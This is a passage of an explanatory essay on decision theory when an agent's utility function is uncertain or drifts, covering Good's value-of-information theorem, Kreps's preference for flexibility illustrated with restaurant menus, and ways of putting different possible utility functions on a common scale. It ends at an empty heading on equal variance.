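# Deciding when the utility function is unknown and changing

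## What a fixed decision problem assumes, and what an uncertain utility function adds

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be certain what each choice will lead to. In the standard version, the agent may be unsure about the world, but it already knows how good every possible result would be. In many real choices, the agent is also unsure how the results ought to be judged, and the right standard may change before the results arrive. Someone who books a holiday a year ahead has to guess what she will enjoy by then. A son choosing between two care homes for his mother may know every fact about both homes and still not know whether she would put company before quiet.

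Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied these choices using different vocabularies, so a few common terms make their results easier to compare. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent choosing under risk prefers the option with the higher expected number. *Ordinary uncertainty* means not knowing which state of the world obtains, while the utility of each outcome is settled. *Objective uncertainty* means not knowing which utility function should score the outcomes ("objective" in the engineer's sense of the quantity one is trying to maximise). The theory of ordinary uncertainty is old and well developed, and it could be applied to objective uncertainty if the second kind is an instance of the first.

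Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, leans towards the view that doubt about value changes how we interpret the formalism but not the formalism itself, as long as utilities adequately capture an agent's value judgements. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, are more guarded. They hold that one kind of uncertainty can often be converted into another, but only by making it more severe, which leaves the agent with less information for assigning precise numbers. They compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of the carpet to another. When the conversion works depends on what the standard decision problem assumes.

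### States, acts, outcomes and one utility function

The running example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. There are two *acts* (take it, leave it), two *states*, which are features of the world outside her control (rain, no rain), and three *outcomes*: dry but encumbered, wet, or dry and free. Write x(a, s) for the outcome of act a in state s, P(s) for the probability of the state and U for her utility function. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability:

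$$EU(a)=\sum_{s}P(s)\,U(x(a,s))$$

The agent should choose an act for which this sum is highest. With a 60% chance of rain and utilities of 5 for dry but encumbered, 0 for wet and 10 for dry and free, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

This layout comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and Bradley spells out two requirements for it to work. The states must be causally independent of the act, so that the same probabilities apply to every act, and the desirability of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs. The second requirement is easy to break. In Bradley's example, someone is deciding between walking and taking a bus, and the desirability of "paying for a ticket" depends on the month, because the ticket is easy to afford in a normal month but unaffordable in a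 month with a medical emergency. The usual remedy is to describe the outcome more fully, as paying for a ticket while short of money, and much the same remedy works for tastes.

The numbers in a utility function convey more than a ranking of outcomes. The encyclopedia compares the first utility function with a second, U′, which ranks the three outcomes in the same order but reverses the recommended choice.

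| | Dry but encumbered | Wet | Dry and free | Expected utility of taking | Expected utility of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| U′ | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

U and U′ differ in how they space the outcomes. Under U, being dry but encumbered is halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker should carry the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. Under U′, it is a third of the way from worst to best, so she should carry the umbrella only if the chance of rain is above two thirds. If the chance is 60%, she should carry it under U but not under U′.

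The zero point and the size of the unit in U are arbitrary. Multiplying every number in U by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to every number, leaves the ranking of acts unchanged. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

This freedom is harmless for one agent with one utility function, but not when two functions have to be combined, because neither function determines how its unit compares with the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people. If utility measures only preference, Alice's preferences determine her utilities and Bob's determine his, and there is no more reason to equate her 10 with his 10 than to equate an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. The same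 problem arises with two utility functions that one person might turn out to have, where changing the unit of one can reverse the advice.

### What free information is worth

The best-known result about ordinary uncertainty concerns learning before one chooses. I. J. Good, another statistician, published it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose an agent can either pick an act now or first observe, at no cost, which of several possible results E has occurred. Good showed that

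$$\sum_{E}P(E)\,\max_{a}EU(a\mid E)\;\geq\;\max_{a}EU(a)$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best act given the result, averaged over the possible results. The right side is the expected utility of choosing at once. The left side minus the right is the *value of information*, which is never negative.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a short proof. The two sides contain the same terms, but one is an average of maxima and the other is a maximum of averages, and the average of maxima is always at least as large. The inequality also makes sense without algebra, because an agent who has looked can still do whatever she would have done without looking. Looking therefore cannot leave her with a worse plan, and it leaves her with a strictly better one if some result that she thinks possible would make her prefer a different act. For the walker with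 utility function U, a free and perfect forecast raises expected utility from 5 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so the forecast is worth 2.

"Free" has to mean more than having no price. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, states the assumption plainly. Learning must change only the agent's probabilities and leave her options and utility function as they were. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. His test answered the question but used up the match, which removed the option of using it later.

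The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a subtler breach. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes suspense, and somebody offers to tell her who the villain is before she picks. She is better off refusing. The spoiler wouldn't change her taste for suspense, but reading the novel would no longer provide any. Reading a spoiled novel seems to be a different act from reading an unspoiled one, which means that learning who the villain is would change her options.

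Learning can also change the utility function. Neth, writing about machine assistants that ask before they act, notes that asking might change the user's preferences, but sets this complication aside. An analysis of decisions by a person whose tastes are changing has to include it.

The theorem has other limits unrelated to tastes. It requires the agent to be certain that she will revise her probabilities in the standard way and then pick the best act. Neth shows that an agent who thinks she might fail to do so can have reason to turn down free information, as can an agent who gives extra weight to the worst case.

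### The taste state

If the utility function can vary, we can index it by a *taste state* θ, which specifies the utility function that applies at a given time. The utility of outcome x is then u(x, θ). In the umbrella table, for example, θ takes two values, one for a walker who hates getting wet and one for a walker who minds it less.

θ represents only one kind of doubt about how good something is, the kind Bradley calls pure value uncertainty. He illustrates it with a lottery whose prize is a sports car. A person who does not know how fast or how safe the car is has ordinary uncertainty, which a fuller description of the prize would remove. A person who has read the full specifications and still cannot say whether speed matters more than comfort has pure value uncertainty.

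In practice, preferences are harder to separate from other mental states. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the source of this notation, Carroll, Foote and colleagues let θ stand for anything in a person's mind that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods, because methods that infer preferences from behaviour do not distinguish between these. They leave open whether someone who doesn't want a second breakfast straight after the first has changed her preferences or is just full.

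Tastes also need a law of change, which gives the probability of the next taste state from the present one and the act:

$$P(\theta'\mid\theta,a)$$

Carroll and colleagues let the state of the world and the taste state evolve together under one such law, but the part about tastes is enough to separate three situations. In the simplest, θ is unknown but fixed. The mother's liking for company or quiet formed long ago, and her son does not know which she prefers. In the second, θ *drifts*, and the chances of moving from one taste state to another are the same whatever anyone does, as when a child outgrows a toy that her parents are about to buy. In the third, those chances depend on the action a, so the decision-maker has *influence*. Parents who pay for piano lessons are partly choosing whether their child will like the piano. A person can have this influence without intending or noticing it.

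### Four conditions

Uncertainty about the objective can be treated as ordinary uncertainty when four conditions hold. The underlying points come from separate discussions in the literature, but the grouping and names are this reference's own.

The first is a *common scale* for comparing the size of a gain under one utility function with the size of a gain under another. Preferences alone do not provide this scale because they do not determine each function's unit. Without it, the average of u(x, θ) over taste states has no definite meaning.

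A fixed decision problem also assumes a *settled evaluator*, meaning that it is clear whether to judge options by the present utility function, a later one or some mixture. Bradley notes that a person may judge today that seeing the dentist next week would be good, and judge next week that the dentist is best avoided. Knowing both facts for certain does not settle which judgement she should act on, and Carroll and colleagues argue that making θ part of the state does not settle it either.

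*No influence* means that the policy, the rule for what to do after each possible history of observations, does not affect how θ changes over time. This is Savage's first requirement applied to tastes. It also covers half of Good's tacit assumption, because observing is an act, and an observation that changes the observer's tastes changes θ.

The last condition is a *known model of tastes*: probabilities for the present θ, a law for how it changes, and an account of how observations bear on it. Being unsure which of several models is right does not by itself violate this condition. Bradley shows that an agent who assigns weights to several probability functions and averages over them behaves exactly as if she held only their weighted mean. When tastes change, she must average over whole histories of θ, not one step at a time. The condition fails when the agent has no basis for the weights.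 Bradley and Drechsler's warning about severity also applies most strongly in that case, since people seldom have a track record from which to estimate how their values will change.

Eight decision problems, from a restaurant booking to a recommender system, test these conditions, and most of them put at least one under strain.

### Why drift alone leaves the problem ordinary

Suppose all four hold. Take the single choice first. Treat the pair (s, θ) as the state, and describe each outcome as "x, had in taste state θ", just as the fuller description of the bus ticket mentioned the shortage of money. Expected utility becomes

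$$EU(a)=\sum_{s,\theta}P(s,\theta)\,u(x(a,s),\theta)$$

This is the standard formula with a longer list of states. The utilities can be added because they share a common scale, and it is already settled which moment's θ belongs in u. The agent's acts don't affect the probabilities, so she can use one set for every act, which she gets from the known model. If she has nothing more to learn, and tastes are independent of the rest of the world, she can average the utility functions into one beforehand. If she may still learn about θ, she should keep them separate, because what she learns can change which act is best.

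If the utility function drifts, the agent needs one more calculation. Between observations, she uses the law of change to project her probabilities forward. The chance of θ′ tomorrow is the sum, over every θ possible today, of the chance of that θ times P(θ′ | θ). When a new observation comes in, she updates as usual. A captain estimating where an unseen iceberg has moved since the last sighting does the same calculation, and he doesn't need a new theory of decision. Good's theorem also still holds. If the evaluator is next summer's taste, that taste is the hidden state, and a free look at today's taste is evidence about it.

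An invented example shows what does change when the utility function drifts. A woman must book next summer's holiday, either at the sea or in the mountains. The holiday scores 10 if it fits her tastes when she takes it and 0 if it does not. She is equally likely to prefer the sea or the mountains today, and with probability d her preference will have switched by the summer. A free questionnaire would tell her which she prefers today.

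| Chance of a switch, d | Book now, unasked | Fill in the questionnaire, then book | Book on the day, when she knows | Value of the questionnaire | Extra value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The questionnaire is worth 5 − 10d, and the right to wait until the day is worth a further 10d. As her tastes become less stable, learning about them today loses value and keeping the choice open gains exactly as much. The exact match comes from the simple numbers. If she took a holiday every summer, for instance, drift would also give her a reason to ask again each year. But in every row she solves the same kind of problem by the same method, and d changes only the amounts.

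Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for many-step problems. For any rule that scores whole histories of states, tastes and acts, there is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same optimal policies. A Markov decision process is the textbook model of step-by-step choice, in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present state and the act. Their construction puts the history so far, including the taste state θ, into the state. It gives no reward until the final step, when the reward is the score of the whole history. If the agent cannot see θ, the state would include her probabilities over it instead, which is the usual treatment of hidden states.

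Their theorem holds even where acts change θ, so the third condition is stronger than the mathematics requires. With the evaluator fixed for every possible history, a taste that the agent can influence is formally just another variable it can change. The condition is still worth keeping, because without it a gain in score may not come from learning about tastes. In the top row, tastes are stable. If the questionnaire instead made whoever filled it in prefer the sea by summer, the woman could fill it in, book the sea and score 10. She would gain 5 over booking unasked, exactly what the honest questionnaire was worth, but she would have learned nothing about which holiday she would have wanted if nobody had asked.

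## Choosing a restaurant before knowing what one will want to eat

A diner has to book a table well in advance. One restaurant serves only steak, another only salad, and a third both. He will know what he feels like eating by the time he orders. He is choosing a *menu*, a set of options from which he will make the final choice later, whereas the woman booking her holiday mostly had to choose the outcome itself in advance. He therefore needs a way to rank menus while he is still unsure of his taste.

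The idea has roots in economic planning. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans described his 1964 paper as an attempt to express formally a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. In the discussion at the same meeting, he gave the example of a planner who builds a capital stock that can serve many kinds of production. A more specialised stock would be cheaper if the planner already knew what the economy would later want to produce, but the planner gives up some satisfaction now to keep more options open. Koopmans thought the idea important in practice and hard to formalise, and he admitted that his speculations "did not carry very far". *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) later supplied a formal version.

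### Ranking menus

Suppose first that the diner knows what his taste will be. Then he should judge a menu A by the best dish on it:

$$V(A)=\max_{b\in A}u(b)$$

Under this rule, a combined menu is exactly as good as the better of the two menus in it. If he will want steak, adding salad to the steakhouse's menu makes it no better for him. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) point out in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* that a ranking based on this rule can't place {steak, salad} strictly above both {steak} and {salad}. A diner who would pay more for the third restaurant than for either of the others is therefore not acting on a single known utility function.

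Kreps asked which rankings of menus make sense for someone who is unsure of his taste. He took a finite list of dishes and a complete, consistent ranking of all the menus that one can make from it, and imposed two axioms. The first is that a larger menu is never worse:

$$A\supseteq B\;\Rightarrow\;A\succsim B$$

The other axiom, which we can call redundancy, concerns dishes that add nothing. If adding the dishes in B to menu A leaves the diner indifferent, then adding them still leaves him indifferent after A has grown by some further dishes C:

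$$A\sim A\cup B\;\Rightarrow\;A\cup C\sim A\cup B\cup C$$

A diner who likes long menus for their own sake can break the redundancy axiom. Suppose he is indifferent between a menu of one dish and a menu of two, but prefers a menu of three. Adding steak to a menu of salad then doesn't improve it for him, but adding steak to a menu of salad and soup does, even if he would never order the steak.

Kreps proved that a ranking obeys both axioms if and only if there are a finite set of taste states θ and utilities u(b, θ) such that the diner ranks menus by

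$$V(A)=\sum_{\theta}\max_{b\in A}u(b,\theta)$$

In each taste state, the diner orders the best dish on the menu, and the menu's value is the sum of the utilities of those dishes. The formula has no separate probabilities because each state's probability can be multiplied into its utilities.

A ranking of this form obeys the axioms because an extra dish cannot lower the maximum in any state. If adding the dishes in B to A brings no improvement, then in every state A already has a dish at least as good as any in B, and this remains true after the dishes in C are added.

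The converse is more surprising, but a short construction shows how it works. A menu is *full* if adding any missing dish would make the diner strictly better off. Any menu can be made full by adding every dish that would not improve it on its own, and redundancy guarantees that adding them all together doesn't improve it either. The construction has one taste state for each full menu F. In that state, the diner suffers a penalty if everything he can order is on F, and no penalty otherwise. With two dishes and a preference for having both, the state attached to the steakhouse's menu is a taste for salad. We set the penalties starting with the full menus he likes best and working down. Any larger full menu that contains F is strictly better than F, so its penalty is already set when we reach F, and we can choose F's penalty to give F whatever value the ranking requires. If the values are spaced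 far enough apart, every penalty is positive.

For three dishes or more, the states in this construction can be quite unlike ordinary appetites, so the theorem does not show what is in the diner's mind. Kreps's abstract describes people who choose in this way only as behaving *as if* they were uncertain about future tastes. The theorem identifies the rankings that fit the formula but gives nobody a reason to adopt one. The expected-utility argument does give a reason to prefer the third restaurant, provided that the diner accepts that the meal should be judged by the evening's taste.

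Dekel and colleagues compare this to subjective probability. Savage's axioms identify the choices that amount to having probabilities, and one can use them either to defend probabilities or to find where people depart from them. They thought it was too early to say which use suits menus. They are mainly interested in Kreps's 1992 interpretation, in which the agent cannot list everything that might happen. The diner may have no idea what could put him off steak, such as a bad lunch or a doctor's letter, but he can still care how satisfied he will be. The taste states then stand in for events he cannot name. Kraus and Sagi offer another account of flexibility, in which the agent may be unable to rank all of her future decisions. Their theory reduces to the standard one when she can.

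### When the extra dish is worth something

Suppose the diner will want steak with probability 0.9 and salad with probability 0.1. A meal he wants scores 1 and the other scores 0. The steakhouse then has an expected score of 0.9, the salad bar 0.1, and the restaurant that serves both 1, because he can get what he wants either way. The flexibility value is how much higher the larger menu scores than the best smaller menu inside it, which here is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If all three restaurants cost the same and cook equally well, he should book the one that serves both.

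The example meets all four conditions from the previous section. Satisfying either appetite scores 1, so both are measured on a common scale. The diner's taste at dinner is the one that counts, the booking does not change it, and the diner knows the probabilities.

The third restaurant is worth 1 only because he will know his taste when he orders. If he had to order when booking, he would choose steak and expect 0.9, the same as at the steakhouse. The entire flexibility value of 0.1 is therefore the value of information about his taste.

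A longer menu may add nothing for a diner who only partly knows his appetite. Suppose that, whichever dish he wants, he identifies it with probability q. He orders the right dish with probability q if he follows that judgment, and with probability 0.9 if he always orders steak, so the flexibility value is q − 0.9 when q is above 0.9, and zero otherwise. A diner who reads his appetite correctly 95% of the time gains 0.05 from the longer menu, and one who reads it correctly 80% of the time gains nothing. The taste states in a menu model therefore include only differences that the diner expects to notice before he orders.

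### Booking further ahead

Drift changes how the flexibility value depends on the date of the meal. As an illustration, suppose the diner knows that he wants steak today, and that each night there is a 0.05 chance that his taste flips from steak to salad or from salad to steak. Let pₙ be the chance that he wants salad n nights from now. He wants salad the next night if he wanted it already and did not flip, or if he wanted steak and did flip, so

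$$p_{n+1}=0.95\,p_n+0.05\,(1-p_n)$$

Starting from p₀ = 0, this gives

$$p_n=\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{2}$$

The steakhouse is worth 1 − pₙ and the restaurant with both dishes is worth 1, so the value of flexibility is also pₙ. The table compares this diner with three others. One has a known taste that never changes, and the other two are only 90% sure of their present taste but will know it by dinner.

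| Nights ahead | Sure of steak today, taste fixed | Sure of steak today, taste drifts | 90% sure of steak today, taste fixed | 90% sure of steak today, taste drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

If the diner's taste is fixed and he knows it, flexibility is worth nothing, however early he books. If his taste is fixed but he doesn't know it, flexibility is worth the same amount however early he books. If his taste drifts, flexibility is worth more the earlier he books, but its value levels off at 0.5, where he can no longer use today's taste to predict the evening's. When he books thirty nights ahead, the value is nearly the same whether he started out certain of his taste or only 90% sure.

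Suppose the restaurant with both dishes cooks each of them a little less well, so that a meal he wants scores 0.8 there. The better choice then depends on how far ahead he books. Up to four nights ahead, the steakhouse is better, with an expected score of at least 0.83. At five nights, its expected score falls just below 0.8, and he should switch to the more flexible restaurant. Koopmans's planner makes the same trade when he accepts a less economical capital stock because it has more uses.

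The diner could also wait before booking. If he chooses between the steakhouse and the salad bar ten nights ahead, he expects 0.67. If he waits until the night before and books whichever suits him then, he expects 0.95. Waiting is worth 0.28 to him if both places still have a table.

### Which tastes a ranking reveals

So far the taste states have been given, but an observer who sees only how someone ranks menus has to infer them. Kreps's theorem guarantees that some set of states fits, and Dekel and colleagues show that very different sets can fit the same ranking. Their example is an agent who likes any menu better the more items it has, out of three in all. With dishes for the items, each of these sets of utilities produces that ranking:

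| Dish | First set: state 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Second set: state 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first set of utilities and 3, 5 and 6 under the second, so both sets rank larger menus higher. But no ranking of the dishes appears in both sets. Under the first, the diner always has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two dishes, while under the second he is never indifferent. To guess what he would order if his favourite ran out, an observer would need to know which set was right.

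Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose a menu has two items, salad and a coin toss between steak and fish. We can tell the two sets apart by asking whether the diner would want a third item, a coin toss between salad and steak. Under the first set, one of the existing items is always at least as good as the new one, so the menu is worth 5 with or without it. Under the second, the new item is the best choice in state 2, where it scores 1.5 and the others score 1, so adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5.

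They prove that, in general, if the diner's later preferences all follow expected utility, his ranking of menus of lotteries determines the set of possible later preferences essentially uniquely. A continuous ranking can be represented by such a set under weak conditions, mainly that he is indifferent to being allowed to randomise among the items already on a menu. The theorem does not require larger menus to be better, so it also covers people who want some temptations off the menu.

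They concede that menus of lotteries are artificial for food, but point out that a diner cares about spices, texture and temperature, so ordering a dish by name is already a gamble on those. Identifying the taste states also gives a meaning to "more uncertain about one's taste", since a ranking that shows more uncertainty in their sense must have a larger set of these states. It does not determine how probable each state is.

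### Telling a likely taste from a strong one

A menu's value depends on each taste state only through the product of the state's probability and its utilities, so multiplying the probability by some factor and dividing the utilities by the same factor leaves every menu's value unchanged. We therefore can't tell from a diner's ranking of menus whether he insists on having salad available because he expects to want it often or because he expects to want it rarely but strongly.

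In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski (2013) separates the two using public events that affect the probability of each taste. In his example, a retailer signs a contract with a supplier today and will privately learn tomorrow whether demand is high or low. The contract cannot depend on demand, because the supplier does not see it, but the quantities it lets the retailer choose from can depend on a published index of consumer confidence. Such contracts reveal how the retailer trades off gains at high confidence against gains at low confidence.

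The method also works for the diner, with weather as the public event. Suppose cold and hot evenings are equally likely, and he wants steak with probability 0.9 when it is cold and 0.6 when it is hot. An observer wants to infer these two probabilities. Kitchens sometimes run out of steak and serve salad instead, so the observer offers the diner reservations that make an order for steak more likely to succeed in one kind of weather. This helps him only if he wants steak, and we assume that getting the steak he wants is then worth the same to him in either weather. He will be indifferent between adding 2 percentage points to the chance of success on cold evenings and adding 3 on hot ones, because 0.9 × 2 = 0.6 × 3. The value of getting the steak cancels, so the observer learns that he is 1.5 times as likely to want steak when it is cold as when it is hot. Similar offers about salad show that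 he is a quarter as likely to want salad when it is cold. The only probabilities of wanting steak that fit both ratios are 0.9 on cold evenings and 0.6 on hot ones.

Sadowski's theorem requires at least as many independent patterns of belief across the public events as there are relevant tastes. It also requires that the events change only the probabilities of tastes, not the utility within each taste. This second requirement is the weaker part of the method, because Sadowski also shows that it places no restriction on choices between contracts. If hot weather also made steak less enjoyable to a diner who wanted it, the observer would infer the wrong probabilities, and the diner's choice of reservations would not reveal the error.

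Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine a person's ranking of menus with a record of what he later orders. An observer can infer the probabilities of his tastes from how often he picks each dish from each menu, and then infer their intensities from his ranking of menus. This puts his taste states on a common scale, so the observer can compare what he gains from steak in one state with what he gains from salad in another, and work out how much he loses if a dish disappears from the menu.

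This depends on the diner predicting his own tastes correctly, which Ahn and Sarver can check with two tests. First, if he values adding a dish to a menu, he must sometimes order it from that menu. Second, if he sometimes orders a dish for a reason other than breaking a tie, he must have valued having it there. A diner who pays for a menu with salad and then orders steak every time fails the first test. He may have wrongly expected to want salad, or he may enjoy having options he never uses. A diner who passes the first test but fails the second has tastes he did not foresee. Ahn and Sarver can still estimate how often these tastes occur, but not how much they matter to him, because he did not take them into account when choosing a menu.

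The method needs a great many observations, and Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that a diner who discovers an unforeseen taste may rank menus differently afterwards. Drift adds another difficulty. Over the years, the diner whose taste flips one night in twenty will order steak on about half of his evenings, but when he wants steak today, he is right to give it a probability of 0.95 for tomorrow. The observed frequencies must therefore come from evenings that followed the same known taste by the same number of days as the evening he is planning for.

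### Dinner every night

Kreps's diner chooses a menu once and eats once. Most choices about spending and saving repeat, and today's choice affects which options will be available tomorrow. Krishna and Sadowski (2010), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, extend the model to this setting. An option tonight is now a pair (b, B), where b is what the person consumes and B is the menu that he will face tomorrow. If θ is last night's taste and θ′ is tonight's, the value of a menu has roughly this form:

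$$V(A,\theta)=\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta'\mid\theta)\,\max_{(b,B)\in A}\big[u(b,\theta')+\delta\,V(B,\theta')\big]$$

The *discount factor* δ is the weight he gives to tomorrow relative to today. He learns tonight's taste, then weighs tonight's meal against the menu he will have left. Krishna and Sadowski treat two cases. In one, each night's taste is independent of the night before, so P(θ′ | θ) does not depend on θ. In the other, tastes follow a Markov process, as they do for the diner whose taste flips with probability 0.05.

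In both cases, they show that behaviour uniquely determines the probabilities of tastes, their relative intensities and the discount factor. When tastes are independent, the extra information comes from tomorrow's menu, which is worth the same to the diner whatever he wants tonight. How much of that menu he would give up for steak tonight therefore measures how strongly he wants the steak.

The two cases also differ in what they imply about booking early. If each night brings a fresh draw with a 0.9 chance of steak, a choice of dishes is worth 0.1 whether the dinner is tomorrow or a month away, and delaying the booking helps only if the diner can wait until he knows that evening's taste. The value of flexibility grows with lead time only when tastes persist from night to night but still drift. Today's taste is then a good guide to tomorrow's but a poor one to next month's, so the diner can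 safely commit for tomorrow and should keep next month open. *Randomly evolving tastes and delayed commitment* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2021) studies this link between the correlation of tastes over time and the wish to delay commitment. In the published version of their earlier paper, Krishna and Sadowski (2014) let the chances of each taste depend on an observable state of the world that follows a Markov process. A diner's appetite could then vary from evening to evening around a level that shifts with the seasons.

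Someone who may suddenly want to spend more has a reason to hold assets that are easy to sell, just as the diner has a reason to prefer the longer menu. *Preferences with Taste Shock Representations* (2016) uses this reasoning to link the volatility of prices to the liquidity premium, the extra return that investors require for holding an asset that is hard to sell. If changes in taste cause some of the volatility, higher volatility should go together with a higher premium.

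## Choosing for someone who may have either of two utility functions

Suppose an adviser has to book dinner for a client before she can reach him. The client knows what he likes, but she doesn't. She thinks he wants steak with probability 0.9 and salad with probability 0.1, the same probabilities as for the diner in the previous section. That diner was booking for himself and could at least ask himself how much a steak evening matters to him compared with a salad evening, but the adviser can't ask her client.

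The obvious method is to work out the expected utility of each option under every utility function that the client might have, and then average the results using the probabilities of those functions. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, calls this average *expected expected utility*:

$$EEU(a)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,EU_{\theta}(a)$$

The two expectations are over the state of the world and the client's utility function. The same idea underlies both the theory of games in which players are unsure of one another's payoffs and several proposals for software that asks users about their preferences and then chooses for them.

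### Changing the unit changes the advice

If a meal the client wants scores 1 and the other scores 0, the steakhouse has an expected expected utility of 0.9 and the salad bar 0.1. Multiplying the salad lover's utilities by ten doesn't change which meal he prefers or which gambles he would accept, so the new numbers describe him as well as the old ones did. But the salad bar now scores 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, which beats the steakhouse's 0.9, so the adviser books the salad bar. Any multiplier above 9 reverses her advice.

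The walker with the umbrella did not have this problem, because she has only one utility function and its unit doesn't affect her choice. She could reverse the advice only by rescaling the utilities of the dry-weather outcomes but not the rainy ones, and that would change the gambles she was willing to accept.

Boutilier looks to the axioms behind expected utility for conditions under which the average gives sensible decisions. We can see these conditions in how the axioms let us measure utility. The client's worst outcome has utility 0 and his best has utility 1. Any outcome in between has utility p, where p is the probability at which he would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.

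Suppose every utility function he might have ranks the same outcome best and the same outcome worst. The adviser can then replace each dish, in each taste state, with a gamble between those two outcomes that he would find equally good, where p is the probability of the best one. Averaging p over the taste states gives his overall chance of the best outcome. If moving from the worst outcome to the best is worth the same in every taste state, she can simply maximise that chance, as in an ordinary decision problem.

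In the steak example, the best outcome is steak in one taste state and salad in the other. The adviser must therefore also judge whether steak is worth as much to a steak lover as salad is to a salad lover. Two people who agree on the best and worst outcomes can still differ in how much they care which one they get, so agreement would not entirely remove the need for this judgement.

The zero point matters less here. Adding 5 to every number in the salad lover's function raises the expected utility of both restaurants by 0.5, so their order doesn't change. Both rise equally because the booking doesn't affect which taste the client has.

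### Three ways to set the scale

Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend averaging by default, weighting each theory's score for an act by the probability that the theory is true. But a theory that only compares acts and gambles on acts has an arbitrary unit, just as a person's utility function does. Most of the proposed scales for people therefore have counterparts for moral theories.

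Steak is too far ahead in the first example to make comparing scales interesting, so suppose the adviser has another client she is less sure about. The restaurant offers two dishes at first, then adds tripe.

| | Steak | Salad | Tripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak lover (probability 0.6) | 10 | 0 | −6 |
| Salad lover (probability 0.4) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Each row represents one possible client correctly, but nothing yet connects the units of the two rows. *Equal range* rescales both functions so that the distance between the best and worst options is the same in each. *Equal variance* rescales them so that the average squared distance of the options from their mean is the same in each. *Substantive comparison* uses a judgement about what the possible clients care about. For example, the adviser might have reason to think that both would mind each minute of waiting for a table equally, and that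 the steak lover would wait 20 minutes to have steak instead of salad, while the salad lover would wait 40 minutes to have salad instead of steak.

The next table shows how much each possible client gains from having his favourite dish instead of its rival, multiplied by the probability that he is the actual client. The units differ from row to row, so only the comparison within a cell matters.

| Scale | Steak and salad on offer | Tripe added |
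|---|---|---|
| Equal range | Steak, 0.60 to 0.40 | Salad, 0.400 to 0.375 |
| Equal variance | Steak, 1.20 to 0.80 | Steak, 0.91 to 0.85 |
| Equal dislike of waiting | Salad, 16 to 12 | Salad, 16 to 12 |

Under equal range, adding a dish that nobody will order changes the choice from steak to salad. Tripe widens the steak lover's range from 10 to 16, so his preference for steak over salad shrinks to 10/16 of its former weight, while the salad lover's preference keeps its full weight. Steak still wins under equal variance, but only because the steak lover doesn't dislike tripe enough. If he scored it at −10 instead of −6, salad would win by 0.85 to 0.73.

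#### Equal range

Equal range is the oldest of these scales, and it is convenient. In work on software that learns what a user wants, *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) assumes that all the utility functions in its database are already normalised, and *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* puts every function the user might have between 0 and 1 before averaging. In ethics, Ted Lockhart proposed equal range as a principle of fair competition among moral theories. He compared it to counting each voter's ballot equally, however strongly the voter feels.

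Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a problem with always scoring a person's worst outcome 0. In his example, Michael keeps imagining worse and worse things that could happen to the people he loves. Each one becomes his new worst outcome and gets the score 0, which raises his utility for everything else, including a lemon ice cream, even though imagining torture doesn't make the ice cream more valuable to him.

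*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, gives a case that shows how much this can matter. Sophie gives 1% probability to a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. The absolutist theory puts nearly every act close to one end of its scale or the other. Under equal range, the lie is therefore as bad on that theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth, even if she gives the absolutist theory a probability of only 0.000001%.

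#### Equal variance

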